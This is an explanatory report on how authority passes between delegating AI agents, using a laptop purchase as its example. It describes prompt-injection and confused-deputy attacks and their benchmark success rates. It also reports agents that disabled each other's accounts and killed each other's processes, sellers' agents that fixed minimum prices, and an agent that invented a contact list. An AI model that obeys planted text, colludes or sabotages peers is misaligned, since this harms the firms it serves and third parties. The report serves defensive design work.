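# Delegation and collusion among AI agents without stable trust boundaries

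## Why trust boundaries move when agents delegate

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with tools and can take several actions towards a goal. An agent delegates when it passes a task, and often some of its authority, to another agent. Agents collude when they coordinate to benefit some or all of themselves at the expense of the people they should serve or of third parties. Both subjects belong to the study of multi-agent systems, in which two or more agents can affect what the others do or know. The field draws on long-standing work in computer security on programs that act for someone else, and in economics on sellers who coordinate when they should compete.

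Most agent systems are still simple. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study commissioned by the Australian government, drew on consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. By mid-2026 these businesses mostly ran agents for internal work that a person could review, or narrow customer-facing agents under strict limits. They rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, except in programming, where commercial tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Some businesses had also begun using agents to deal with outsiders. Walmart uses Pactum's agents to negotiate with suppliers, though people still answer for the suppliers, and in January 2026 Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases.

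### A purchase of 50 laptops

Suppose a firm authorises its purchasing agent to spend $50,000 on 50 laptops. The purchasing agent divides the job among three other agents the firm runs. A research agent compares models and looks for sellers, a negotiation agent bargains with the agents of four suppliers, and a payment agent can move money out of the firm's account.

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The firm is the principal of its four agents, and a manager speaks for it day to day. Each supplier is the principal of its own agent. The purchasing agent is an orchestrator, an agent that splits a task and assigns the parts, and the three agents that receive the parts are sub-agents. Peers are agents in the same environment, neither of which is superior or subordinate to the other. The research agent and the payment agent are peers, and the negotiation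 agent is a peer of each of the four agents it bargains with. A delegation chain is the sequence of agents through which a task and the authority for it pass. In this case, the chain runs from the firm to the purchasing agent to the payment agent. Each step depends on a handoff, the message by which one agent passes a task or a result to another.

These messages have so much influence because anything that enters an agent's input can alter its next action. Reid and colleagues describe a cycle in which the agent plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The language model does the planning, but it only produces output such as text. Surrounding software, called the harness, turns that output into actions (a search, an email, a bank transfer) and feeds the results back to the model as new input.

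Much of this traffic uses two open standards. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, gives agents a common way to find and call external tools and data sources. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in 2025, lets agents from different developers describe their abilities to one another, delegate tasks and return results.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments on the company's Claude models, found that agents work together efficiently when each can treat another as a tool, with a well-defined request and reply. They have more trouble with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear place in a hierarchy. The purchasing agent's request for a list of suitable laptops is close to a tool call, but four rounds of haggling with a supplier's agent require it to deal with a peer that has its own goals.

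A trust boundary is a line where a system must check messages, identities and requests before relying on them. A boundary between the negotiation agent and the suppliers' agents, the obvious place for one, covers only a small fraction of the ways the eight agents can reach each other.

### Routes for text and authority

Eight agents make 28 possible pairs. The firm's plan uses seven of them: the purchasing agent with each of its three sub-agents, and the negotiation agent with each of the four suppliers' agents. The other 21 are three pairs among the firm's sub-agents, twelve between the suppliers' agents and the firm's other agents, and six among the suppliers' agents. Reid and colleagues define a link as any channel through which one agent affects another, including a file system that both can read and write. By that definition, many of the unplanned pairs have a link even though nobody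 built one. A supplier's agent that writes product pages can influence the research agent, and one that sends invoices can influence the payment agent.

| Route | Text that can pass | Authority that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Manager to purchasing agent | The order, later corrections | The $50,000 limit and any change to it |
| Purchasing agent to and from each sub-agent | Task descriptions, shortlists, draft terms, receipts | The share of the budget and the tool access that a task needs |
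| Sub-agent to sub-agent | Target prices, notice of an agreed deal, bank details | A request that the recipient carries out with its own permissions |
| Negotiation agent to and from suppliers' agents | Quotes, contract terms, attachments, links | An acceptance that commits the firm |
| Suppliers' agents to payment agent | Invoices, changes of bank account | None by design, though an invoice can prompt a payment |
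| Web pages and reviews to research agent | Product claims, some of them written by suppliers | None by design, though the agent may follow orders planted in a page |
| Outside tools, to and from any agent | Tool descriptions, search terms, results | Login details that the agent sends with a request |
| Shared files | The comparison sheet, the draft contract | Passwords or payment credentials that someone left in a file |
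| Memory kept between tasks | Notes from this purchase or an earlier one | A standing permission that nobody withdrew |
| Any agent to a new agent that it starts | Copied instructions and background | Whatever permissions the first agent passes on |
| Any agent to the manager, and back | Summaries, requests for approval | The approval |
| Supplier's agent to supplier's agent | Private messages, public price lists | None that comes from the firm |

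Shared files and memory are easy to leave out of such a list because agents don't use them to address anyone. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event there when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked an agent running Claude Sonnet to look up the list. That agent found nothing and created an empty file with the list's name. Every agent that later found the file took it as evidence that the list was real, and the four spent days searching for the contents while people repeatedly told them there were none. No attacker was involved, and the file contained nothing that a filter on messages between agents could have caught.

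The right-hand column of the table matters as much as the middle one, because an agent can use another agent's authority by sending it text, without ever being given that authority. The research agent has no access to the firm's account, but if it tells the payment agent that invoice 114 is due and the payment agent pays, the research agent has in effect spent money. Security engineers call the payment agent here a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate authority because someone without that authority induced it to.

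### What changes during a run

Ordinary business software has most of these routes too, but its developers set the boundaries in advance. In a conventional ordering system, they decide which other programs may connect, which account each program runs under and which fields a supplier may fill in. Those decisions hold until somebody releases a new version or edits the configuration. Attackers sometimes break through. In an SQL injection, for instance, an attacker types a value into a form and the database executes it as a command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the supplied value, whatever that value contains.

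In an agent system, the participants, the authority each one holds, and the text that counts as an instruction can all change during a single task.

The participants can change without any decision by the firm. The research agent may find a fifth seller, the negotiation agent may start a helper to read a long contract, and a supplier may replace its agent with one built on a different model halfway through the talks. The tools change as well. Reid and colleagues cite work at the UK AI Security Institute which found that the share of Model Context Protocol tool servers showing signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. An agent that picks a price-comparison tool from a public directory may well be relying on code written by another agent.

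A manager may raise an agent's spending limit, withdraw it or discover that it was wrong from the start. In a scenario that Reid and colleagues construct, a buyer authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. Partway through several days of negotiations, the manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the firm's access system. The agent, which checked its limit only at the start, closes the deal above $10,000. This would be a bookkeeping error if it affected only the firm, but the seller already holds an agreement, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process to undo it. The same delay could affect the laptop purchase at two points, because a correction has to reach the purchasing agent and then the negotiation agent, which may be working from an older handoff.

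The hardest change to control is in whose instructions an agent follows. A language model receives the manager's order, a supplier's offer and the text of a web page as parts of one input, and has to infer which to obey. Developers train models to rank some sources above others, but the surrounding software doesn't enforce that ranking, so a model may not follow it. In prompt injection, someone exploits this weakness by placing text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. Delegation makes the problem worse because, as Reid and colleagues note, models tend to trust whatever an agent further up the chain passes down. For example, "pay the deposit to the new account" is an order if it comes from the manager, but at most a proposal if it comes from a supplier's agent. If the negotiation agent copies the supplier's sentence into its summary of the deal without recording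 who wrote it, the sentence crosses the trust boundary in a message from a trusted agent, and the payment agent cannot tell whether it is an order or a proposal.

The security company Zenity Labs showed all three changes in one demonstration, which Reid and colleagues describe. Its researchers used a prompt injection to make an agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, create a new chat connection. The agent then accepted Telegram messages from a bot that the researchers controlled. It had treated outside text as an instruction, admitted a new participant, and let that participant make requests of it. This was a proof of concept against one product, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed elsewhere, but it does show that a list of approved contacts made before the work starts may be out of date before the work ends.

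### Three governance tiers

How much a firm can do about this depends on who governs the agents that its own agents interact with. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. It can set permissions, read all the logs and shut everything down, and its agents can trust one another because they come from the same organisation. The firm's four agents, considered alone, are under singular governance. This is still true if the firm rents the language model from an AI company, because the two are jointly running one agent.

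Under federated governance, several organisations place agents in a shared environment under rules they negotiate among themselves or accept from a platform. Each controls only its own agents, and trust between them rests on the shared rules. Reid and colleagues compare this with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because both countries' regulators work within rules set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. The laptop purchase would belong to this tier if the four suppliers sold through a marketplace that verified each agent's owner, fixed the meaning of terms such as "delivery" and settled disputes. Federated governance can also apply to two departments of one company that have their own budgets and rival interests.

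In open environments, no authority covers all the participants. Some may adopt common standards voluntarily, but an agent has to verify each counterparty for itself or treat it as untrusted. If the research agent finds a cheaper seller on the open web and the negotiation agent writes to it, that exchange is in the open tier, even though marketplace rules bind all the other suppliers.

The tiers mainly help identify who can apply a remedy. They are a poor guide to how much harm to expect, because the risks of the first tier persist in the other two and a carelessly run in-house system can do more damage than a tightly restricted public one. Reid and colleagues present the tiers as an analytical framework and do not claim to have measured failure rates in each.

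They also warn that a firm can put its own system in the wrong tier. Systems that face customers or suppliers are often built on the assumption that a person is at the other end. If a customer connects through an AI browser, or a supplier's salesperson hands the inbox to an assistant, the system now contains an agent that the firm neither controls nor governs. This can happen without any change to the firm's own software, and the firm may not be notified. The same study also says that an organisation enters a higher tier by choosing to operate there, which is consistent with the warning only if opening a channel to outsiders already counts as that choice. For the laptop purchase, it is prudent to assign the tier according to who or what could be answering the negotiation agent's emails, including after the firm has stopped checking.

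### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

A tier describes who governs the agents but not what they are trying to achieve, which varies a great deal between failures. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures by whether the agents have the same objectives and whether anyone wants them to cooperate.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that have the same objective, meaning that they rank the possible outcomes identically, as members of a team that wins or loses together would. Two agents that each want to win the same prize don't meet this definition. In the laptop purchase, every agent wants the firm to stay within its budget, but the research agent might report a price of $980 per machine before tax and the negotiation agent might read it as the full price. The order would then appear to cost $49,000, when a 10% tax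 brings it to $53,900.

Hammond and colleagues trained one language model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of moving left. In simulated traffic, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The models were versions of GPT-3.5, now several generations old, and Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating. Later evidence only partly supports this. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game together over 12 hours, two of its older models left most of their proposed code changes unmerged in the largest groups, often because the changes clashed. Newer models merged far more, but two of them, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, did so largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet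 5 combined a high merge rate with real work on shared code.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict, among agents whose objectives differ but overlap, as any result that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that another result would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. Suppose the firm would pay up to $1,000 per laptop and a supplier would accept $900. If the talks collapse, that is conflict, because any price between those figures would have suited both. A sale at $990 favors the supplier but is not a conflict, because a lower price would help the firm only at the supplier's expense.

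Agents can come into conflict even when they have the same owner. In another experiment, Anthropic had three copies of the same model rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, without telling any of them about the others. The agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly killed each other's processes. Across 120 runs per model, most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent locked the others out before making peace. Hammond and colleagues had warned that greater ability might make conflict and collusion worse, since a capable agent pursues its own objective more effectively. The truces are evidence against a simple version of that warning, but the lockouts are consistent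 with it.

Collusion reverses the problem because the agents cooperate and harm someone else. In the familiar case of price collusion, the four suppliers' agents would keep laptop prices high instead of undercutting one another. Hammond and colleagues point out that the usual definitions, which stress secrecy and rule-breaking, fit AI systems imperfectly, because it can be hard to attribute an intention to a pricing program and existing law may not cover what it does. They also apply the term to agents that have no reason to compete but whose joint conduct is unwelcome. If the firm told its research agent to check the negotiation agent's work, and each came to approve whatever the other produced, that would be collusion within a single organisation.

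Some failures fit none of these descriptions because they come from an agent's weaknesses rather than its objectives. A payment agent that pays a forged invoice has been deceived, but its goals may be sound. Hammond and colleagues treat such vulnerabilities separately, as conditions that can contribute to the other failures.

The distinctions matter because a remedy for one failure can encourage another. Anthropic suggests that a common forum, where agents can agree on procedures, might keep groups from overloading a shared resource. But in its pricing experiment, sellers' agents with a private channel used it to agree on minimum prices by the third round. The firm has good reason to let its own four agents share information about tax and delivery dates, but no good reason to put the four suppliers' agents in the same conversation, and it cannot stop them from talking elsewhere.

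## Granting authority to a delegate

The manager's order for 50 laptops is written in English, but a bank or a supplier's ordering system accepts only requests that include a credential, such as a password, key or token. The purchasing agent needs credentials for the whole job and must pass some of that authority to its three sub-agents. How it does this largely determines what an attacker gains by taking over one of them.

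### The confused deputy

The term "confused deputy" comes from an accident on a commercial computer in the 1970s, recounted in Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers, let customers run a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. A customer could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff had given it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

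Every component had worked as designed. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write to the billing file, and it did. The customer did not have permission, but nothing in the request showed that the compiler was writing on the customer's behalf. Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its owner and its user, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given write.

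Hardy found the obvious fixes inadequate. A list of sensitive file names would go out of date whenever someone added a file. Engineers added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references to resources that also carry permission to use them. Instead of typing a file name, the customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it.

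When another agent asks the payment agent to pay an invoice, the payment agent is in much the same position as the compiler, because the bank checks only whether the payment agent is allowed to pay.

Language models make the problem worse. Tymshare's compiler kept the customer's file name separate from its own instructions, but a model reads both as text. Sub-agents also trust messages from further up the chain, as Reid and colleagues observed. This trust is usually reasonable, since most of what an orchestrator sends reflects what the manager wants, but it leads a sub-agent to treat a planted request as already approved.

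*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo et al., 2026) measured how readily two small open models make this mistake. It gave each model the role of a sub-agent and planted an attacker's instruction in a tool's output, in shared memory or in a message from another agent. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 trials and Llama-3.2-3B in 44 of 45. Stronger models resist better, though not completely. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites two sets of results for frontier models. In the Gray Swan IPI Arena, 272,000 injection attacks on 13 models succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. A benchmark called TRAP found rates of 13% to 43% across six models.

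Even the lowest of these rates is worrying for an agent that can move money and regularly reads text from strangers. Recent proposals therefore assume that the model will sometimes fail and put the check in ordinary software outside it. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) requires such software to keep an agent within the authority that someone explicitly delegated to it, even if an attacker controls everything the agent's model writes.

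### Bearer tokens, token exchange and capability tokens

The simplest arrangement is a shared bearer token, a credential that works for whoever holds it. Many web services issue such tokens under OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user give one service access to data at another without sharing a password. In the laptop purchase, the purchasing agent would receive one token covering the whole job and give each sub-agent a copy. Every request to the bank would then carry the same credential, so the bank could not distinguish the payment agent from the research agent, or either from a thief who had found the token in a log file.

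*AI Identity* (2026) traces this weakness to OAuth 2.0's assumptions that a person is present to give consent and that delegation has only one hop, from one client to one server. A chain of agents violates both. Developers who use the standard unmodified end up with agents that replay the user's token or hold broad keys that never change.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 specification by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, was designed for longer chains. A program presents a token to an authorisation server and receives a different one. The new token may support impersonation, in which the request looks as if it came from the user, or delegation, in which the token identifies both the user and the program. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends delegation, with the user in one field (usually "sub") and the agent in another (usually "act"). The payment agent's token would then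 identify both the manager and the agent. If the payment agent passes the task to a helper, the "act" fields can nest, so that the token lists every agent in the chain.

This gives the bank a useful record and lets it refuse an agent it doesn't expect. But listing the agents in a chain doesn't limit what each may do. Muruaga points out that token exchange does not itself determine how far authority should shrink at each hop. The draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) says that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent the acting party across different kinds of token. *AI Identity* found no widely deployed format that carries a delegation chain a recipient can verify cryptographically.

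Capability tokens apply Hardy's idea to requests sent over a network. A token lists what its holder may do, and any holder can add restrictions but cannot remove them. Macaroons and Biscuit both work this way. The holder of a macaroon adds a condition and computes a new signature from the old one. A recipient with only the new signature cannot recover the less restricted token. The purchasing agent could take its token, add the conditions "web search and comparison sheet only" and "expires at 6 p.m.", and give the result to the research agent. The research agent could restrict the token further for a helper, but it couldn't restore the permission to pay.

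A narrow token can still be stolen, so developers can tie any kind of token to a cryptographic key and require each request to include proof that the sender holds the key. Dantuluri and Sundi treat this protection as separate from narrowing, and a system that delegates needs both.

| Credential | What the bank can verify | What a hijacked research agent can do directly |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bearer token | The token is genuine and covers payments | Pay any invoice within the firm's limit |
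| Exchanged token with user and agent identified | Also which agent is acting, and for whom | Pay, if the server copied the full permissions into its token; the bank's log would show which agent did it |
| Capability token narrowed to research | Also every restriction added along the chain | Search the web and edit the comparison sheet |

### The attenuation rule

Attenuation is the rule that a delegate may receive no more authority than the delegator holds. In its stricter form, it also limits the delegate to what the subtask needs. Let A<sub>k</sub> be the set of actions open to the agent at hop k of a delegation chain, and N<sub>k+1</sub> the set of actions that the next subtask needs. Then

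A<sub>k+1</sub> = A<sub>k</sub> ∩ N<sub>k+1</sub>

An action is allowed only if it belongs to both sets, so no agent further down the chain can do anything the firm did not permit at the start.

Suppose the purchasing agent may search the web, edit the comparison sheet, message suppliers, accept an offer and pay an invoice. It asks for a research agent that can search the web, edit the sheet and read last year's payroll file. The intersection contains only searching the web and editing the sheet. It excludes payment because research does not need it, and the payroll file because the purchasing agent had no access to it. Now suppose a planted instruction on a supplier's web page leads the research agent to call the bank's payment tool. The payment would go through if the agents shared a bearer token, but with attenuation, the software in front of the tool refuses the call because the research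 agent has no permission to pay, whatever that agent writes.

The research agent can still write to the payment agent and ask it to pay. If the payment agent has standing authority over the firm's account, narrowing the research agent's token doesn't prevent such a payment, and the payment agent is again a confused deputy. Under Hardy's remedy, a request for payment should carry the authority for that payment. The purchasing agent would issue a token for one invoice, one amount and one recipient, and the payment agent would use only that token to pay. The research agent would have no such token, so its request would carry no authority to pay.

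Systems that apply the rule differ in how they treat an excessive request. Muruaga's design trims the excess. A scope in that design lists the permitted resources, types of action and classes of data, along with forbidden combinations of actions. At each hop, software outside the agent takes the intersection of the three permitted lists and the union of the forbidden combinations, so no hop can add a permission or remove a prohibition. *L3M* (2026), a runtime for agents that extend themselves and start other agents, refuses the whole request if any part of it exceeds the parent's grant. In the laptop purchase, a refusal might lead somebody to notice the request for the payroll file. Trimming would let the research start sooner but give no sign that anything was wrong.

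Muruaga proves that under his design the damage an agent can do never increases from one hop to the next, but he notes that it may stay the same. If the purchasing agent claims that every subtask needs every permission, it follows the rule at each step but provides no protection. The protection depends on someone accurately describing what each subtask needs.

### Authenticated delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to record that description and attach it to the person who approved it. The method is meant to let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular user, and that the user has permitted the action. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the related standard behind many "sign in with" buttons, and uses three tokens.

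A login service already issues the user's ID token. An agent-ID token describes the agent and can include its abilities and limits, which also matter when a firm judges an agent that somebody else runs. The user signs a delegation token that refers to both ID tokens and states what the agent may do and until when. The manager would log in, register the purchasing agent with the login service and sign the delegation token. Before accepting an order, a supplier's system would check that the signature was valid, the two ID tokens were genuine and the order fell within the delegation token's limits.

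South and colleagues illustrate the need for such limits with a doctor's agent that logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives the agent the full patient record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can only process text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the agent's credential had shown that the agent couldn't process video, the portal could have requested that a person review the recording.

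One proposal distinguishes two ways of limiting an agent. Task scoping specifies what the agent may do, such as "draft a financial report", and resource scoping specifies which files, tools and accounts it may use. The proposal recommends machine-readable resource rules as the foundation, because ordinary software can reliably enforce a rule that a folder is read-only. The effect of an instruction not to reveal "sensitive data" depends on how the model interprets the phrase. Users can still write their wishes in plain language. A model then translates these into formal rules, which the users correct and approve.

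The same method can work between agents. One agent sends another a request in ordinary language and describes its own limits. The recipient replies with a structured account of how it interprets its access, and the first agent or the user approves it. In the laptop purchase, the payment agent might reply "one payment, up to $49,000, to the account on file for supplier C". If the manager had meant supplier B, the reply would show the mistake before any money moved.

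South and colleagues present a design but did not test how accurately models translate instructions into rules. They warn that reviewers may miss errors in a long policy and that a prompt injection could alter the policy while the model is writing it. A firm could require approval more often, but people who receive many requests start approving them without reading them. Separate logins for each service would slow the work, and the login provider could see which services an agent uses. When an agent works in another company's system, the firm may also have to rely on that company to enforce the restrictions.

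A verifiable delegation could also matter in court. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a firm can be responsible for an act it never authorised if a reasonable outsider believed its agent had the authority to perform it. South and colleagues say it is uncertain how the doctrine will apply to AI agents. In one early case, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its website's chatbot had told a customer, and the judge disagreed. A signed delegation would let the supplier check the purchasing agent's authority directly instead of inferring it from appearances.

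### Spending limits shared by several delegates

Suppose the purchasing agent starts five payment agents and allows each to spend $50,000. Each payment agent obeys the attenuation rule because its limit doesn't exceed the purchasing agent's own, but together the five can spend $250,000.

The rule fails here because it compares each delegate only with the agent above it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) distinguishes a ceiling written into a token from a running balance. Two agents can hold permission to search the web at once without harm because exercising it doesn't use it up, but a dollar can be spent only once. The paper notes that AIP, a proposed identity protocol for agents, puts a dollar ceiling in each token but leaves the surrounding software to add up the total. It also cites work that documented 63 budget overruns in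 production systems.

One remedy is a shared counter, from which software deducts each payment before sending it. The software must check the balance and deduct the payment in a single step, or two agents could each see $50,000 remaining and both spend it. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, deducts each sub-agent's spending from both its own budget and its parent's, so a whole branch of agents cannot exceed the limit at its root.

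The alternative is to divide the money in advance, so that the five allowances add up to no more than $50,000. *Concordat* (2026), a framework for structuring agents' interactions, subtracts a delegate's allowance from the parent's budget at the moment of delegation. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could have increased its own spending authority by $10,000 by giving its delegate minus $10,000. The developers fixed the error in the next version. *L3M* treats the allowance as a loan. It refuses a loan larger than the parent's remaining budget and returns the loan when the delegate retires, although its formal guarantee covers only one batch of loans at a time.

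A shared counter lets any delegate use whatever money is left, but a delegate that loses its connection to the counter has to stop. A fixed division lets each delegate carry on alone, but one may run out while another has money it doesn't need. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can avoid this choice completely. If two delegates cannot communicate and both are free to spend the same unallocated dollar, both might spend it.

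Lost messages can break either arrangement. Zhu and Wang give an example with two paid operations, which carries over to the laptops. Delegates A and B each receive $25,000. B spends its share. A sends a payment for $25,000, but the bank's reply never arrives. The controlling software treats A as having failed and returns A's $25,000 to the budget. B spends that too, and then A's original payment clears. Every step looked correct at the time, but the firm has paid $75,000 on a budget of $50,000.

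In Zhu and Wang's design, the software reserves the money before A sends the payment and releases it only when the payment gateway proves that the payment did not and cannot go through. Without that proof, the money stays locked, because silence isn't treated as evidence that no payment happened. This can leave the firm unable to spend money it still has, but overspending by $25,000 would usually be worse. Zhu and Wang support the design with proofs, automated checks of a simplified model, and experiments in which they deliberately crashed two communicating processes. They didn't test it with live language models or in a production system, and the guarantee holds only if every payment passes through a gateway that works correctly.

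### Containing a hijacked agent

Dantuluri and Sundi built two delegation systems and compared them. The default system, which resembled common practice, used one broad bearer token for every agent and left its use up to the model. The other used a broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between agents and tools. At each hop, the broker issues a short-lived token narrowed to the subtask and tied to the receiving agent's identity, and it checks that token on every tool call.

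Both systems were tested against four attacks: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent trying to gain extra permissions and a compromised sub-agent. All four succeeded against the default system, and the broker blocked them all. The broker also withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens. In another test, the attacker presented the victim's identity along with the stolen token, and the token worked. This was expected, because tying a token to an identity helps only if the attacker can't assume that identity.

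The evaluation used 2,000 randomised scenarios in a simulated environment with 8,100 possible combinations of tool and resource. A compromised sub-agent with the bearer token could reach all 8,100, compared with an average of 1.5 under the broker.

Both numbers follow from how Dantuluri and Sundi set up the simulation. They gave the bearer token access to everything and made the subtasks one or two actions long on average, so a broker that worked correctly could hardly have produced any other result. A larger environment would have increased the contrast, and they acknowledge that the size of the reduction depends on the ratio of environment size to subtask size. The simulation does support their more modest point that, with attenuation, the reach of a hijacked agent depends on the size of its task rather than the size of the firm's systems.

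The tests used scripted agents and no live model. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. They have not released the broker's code, so others cannot readily repeat the tests.

Dantuluri and Sundi's review of existing tools is probably more useful to someone choosing one. They ran LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, with a scripted agent and found that out-of-scope tool calls went through by default. They also inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in limits on delegated authority. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system, and developers can add their own limits. The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules are better because they tie each token to a particular server, but they do not narrow authority from one agent to the next. Many operators don't use even the protection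 available. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live remote servers for the protocol, which found that more than 40% exposed tools without any authentication.

### Permitted actions that serve the wrong purpose

Attenuation stops the research agent from making payments, but the payment agent can still pay the wrong invoice. Muruaga addresses part of this problem by checking actions in combination. An agent may need to read confidential files and send email, but the two permissions together let it send the files to an outsider. His system keeps a history of each session outside the agent and refuses an action that would complete a forbidden combination. It also compares every action with a statement of the task's purpose, written before the session starts.

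He tested the system on three public benchmarks. For InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, he checked the attackers' tool calls against the rules without running a model. For AgentDojo, which simulates office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, he ran a live agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. Inserting the call simulates a model that the attacker has already fooled, so the results measure the authorisation system and not the model's resistance to attack.

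| Benchmark | Kind of attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | Disruptive (200 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | Stealthy (200 cases) | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
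| AgentDojo | Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The system works best against attacks that need two steps, such as reading data and then sending it, and worst against direct harm that takes a single permitted action. For example, an agent with permission to pay could make an unauthorised payment, which Muruaga says his system is not meant to prevent. Other software would have to catch this by checking the details of each call, including the amount and the recipient.

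The good results also depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, successful data theft on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. In the AgentDojo tests, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. Fourteen used the same type of action that the task required, such as creating a calendar event, and the other four succeeded because the list didn't forbid reading and then deleting.

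The laptop purchase shows why such a list is hard to write. The negotiation agent has to read the firm's maximum price and also write to the suppliers. If the firm forbids the combination, the agent can't negotiate, but if the firm makes an exception, which Muruaga's design allows, the agent can disclose the maximum price. The history also covers only one session, so the rule doesn't stop an agent that reads the price on Monday and writes to a supplier in a new session on Tuesday. Splitting an attack across sessions this way succeeded in Muruaga's tests.

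The restrictions also interfered with legitimate work. With an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the system denied every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person granting it. In banking, the stricter setting cut completion from 68.8% to 50.0%. Muruaga published his code and data, which makes these results easier to check than those of Dantuluri and Sundi, but he designed the more adaptive attacks himself. He also tested delegation directly in only 99 scenarios, with chains of two to eight hops, and the system gave the expected answer in all of them.

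In DelegateGuard, each grant of permission specifies its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, where the data may go, and how many more times the holder may delegate. A delegate can narrow any of these but not widen them. If the firm cancels a grant, every grant derived from it becomes invalid, which matters when work has to stop partway through.

Tran-Truong and colleagues describe an agent that summarises a confidential contract and has a sub-agent format the summary. The contract contains a planted instruction to send its clauses to an outside web address. The sub-agent's grant allows it to send text only to the user, so the software blocks the transfer even if the model attempts it.

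DelegateGuard blocked all the attackers' actions that Qwen and Llama proposed in the 45 trials. These actions directly violated the grants, so any correct version of the checks would have stopped them. A longer, more informative test with Qwen had 45 attacked runs and 45 ordinary ones, in which agents exchanged messages and could revise a plan after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of the attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in nine with it, and every ordinary task still succeeded. All nine leaks happened in code review, where the sub-agent had permission to post comments that outsiders could read.

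Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no system of this kind can close that gap. Software that ignores a message's contents must treat a harmless comment and one containing a secret identically whenever the sender, purpose, data label and destination are the same, so permission to post the harmless comment also covers the secret. The negotiation agent's emails to suppliers have the same problem, because the firm must allow them and an outsider reads every one.

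A filter that inspects the content can prevent leaks, but it can also block legitimate work. In another of their tests, with 26 attacks, a filter that blocked any message containing the secret prevented every leak. It also blocked four of five legitimate tasks, because those tasks required the agent to send the same information to someone entitled to it. DelegateGuard blocked no legitimate task and let three attacks through, the same number as a plain list of permitted tools. But it refused all ten actions in which an agent continued after the firm had cancelled its task or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination, while the list allowed all ten.

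The original grant matters more than any of the checks further down the delegation chain. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary external destination to the grant "for convenience", 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, even though the software enforced exactly the permissions it had received.

An agent can also fail its principal when there is no attacker and it stays within its permissions. The research agent might stop after looking at three models, or leave the cheapest supplier off the shortlist. The negotiation agent might accept $990 per laptop when $940 was available, and the payment agent would then pay a genuine invoice from an approved supplier, within budget. All the tokens and signatures would be valid. Muruaga states that his system controls which authority an agent can use and in what combinations, but not whether an authorised action is the right one. The firm can find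 that out only by examining the work itself.

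## Choosing how to trust agents run by others

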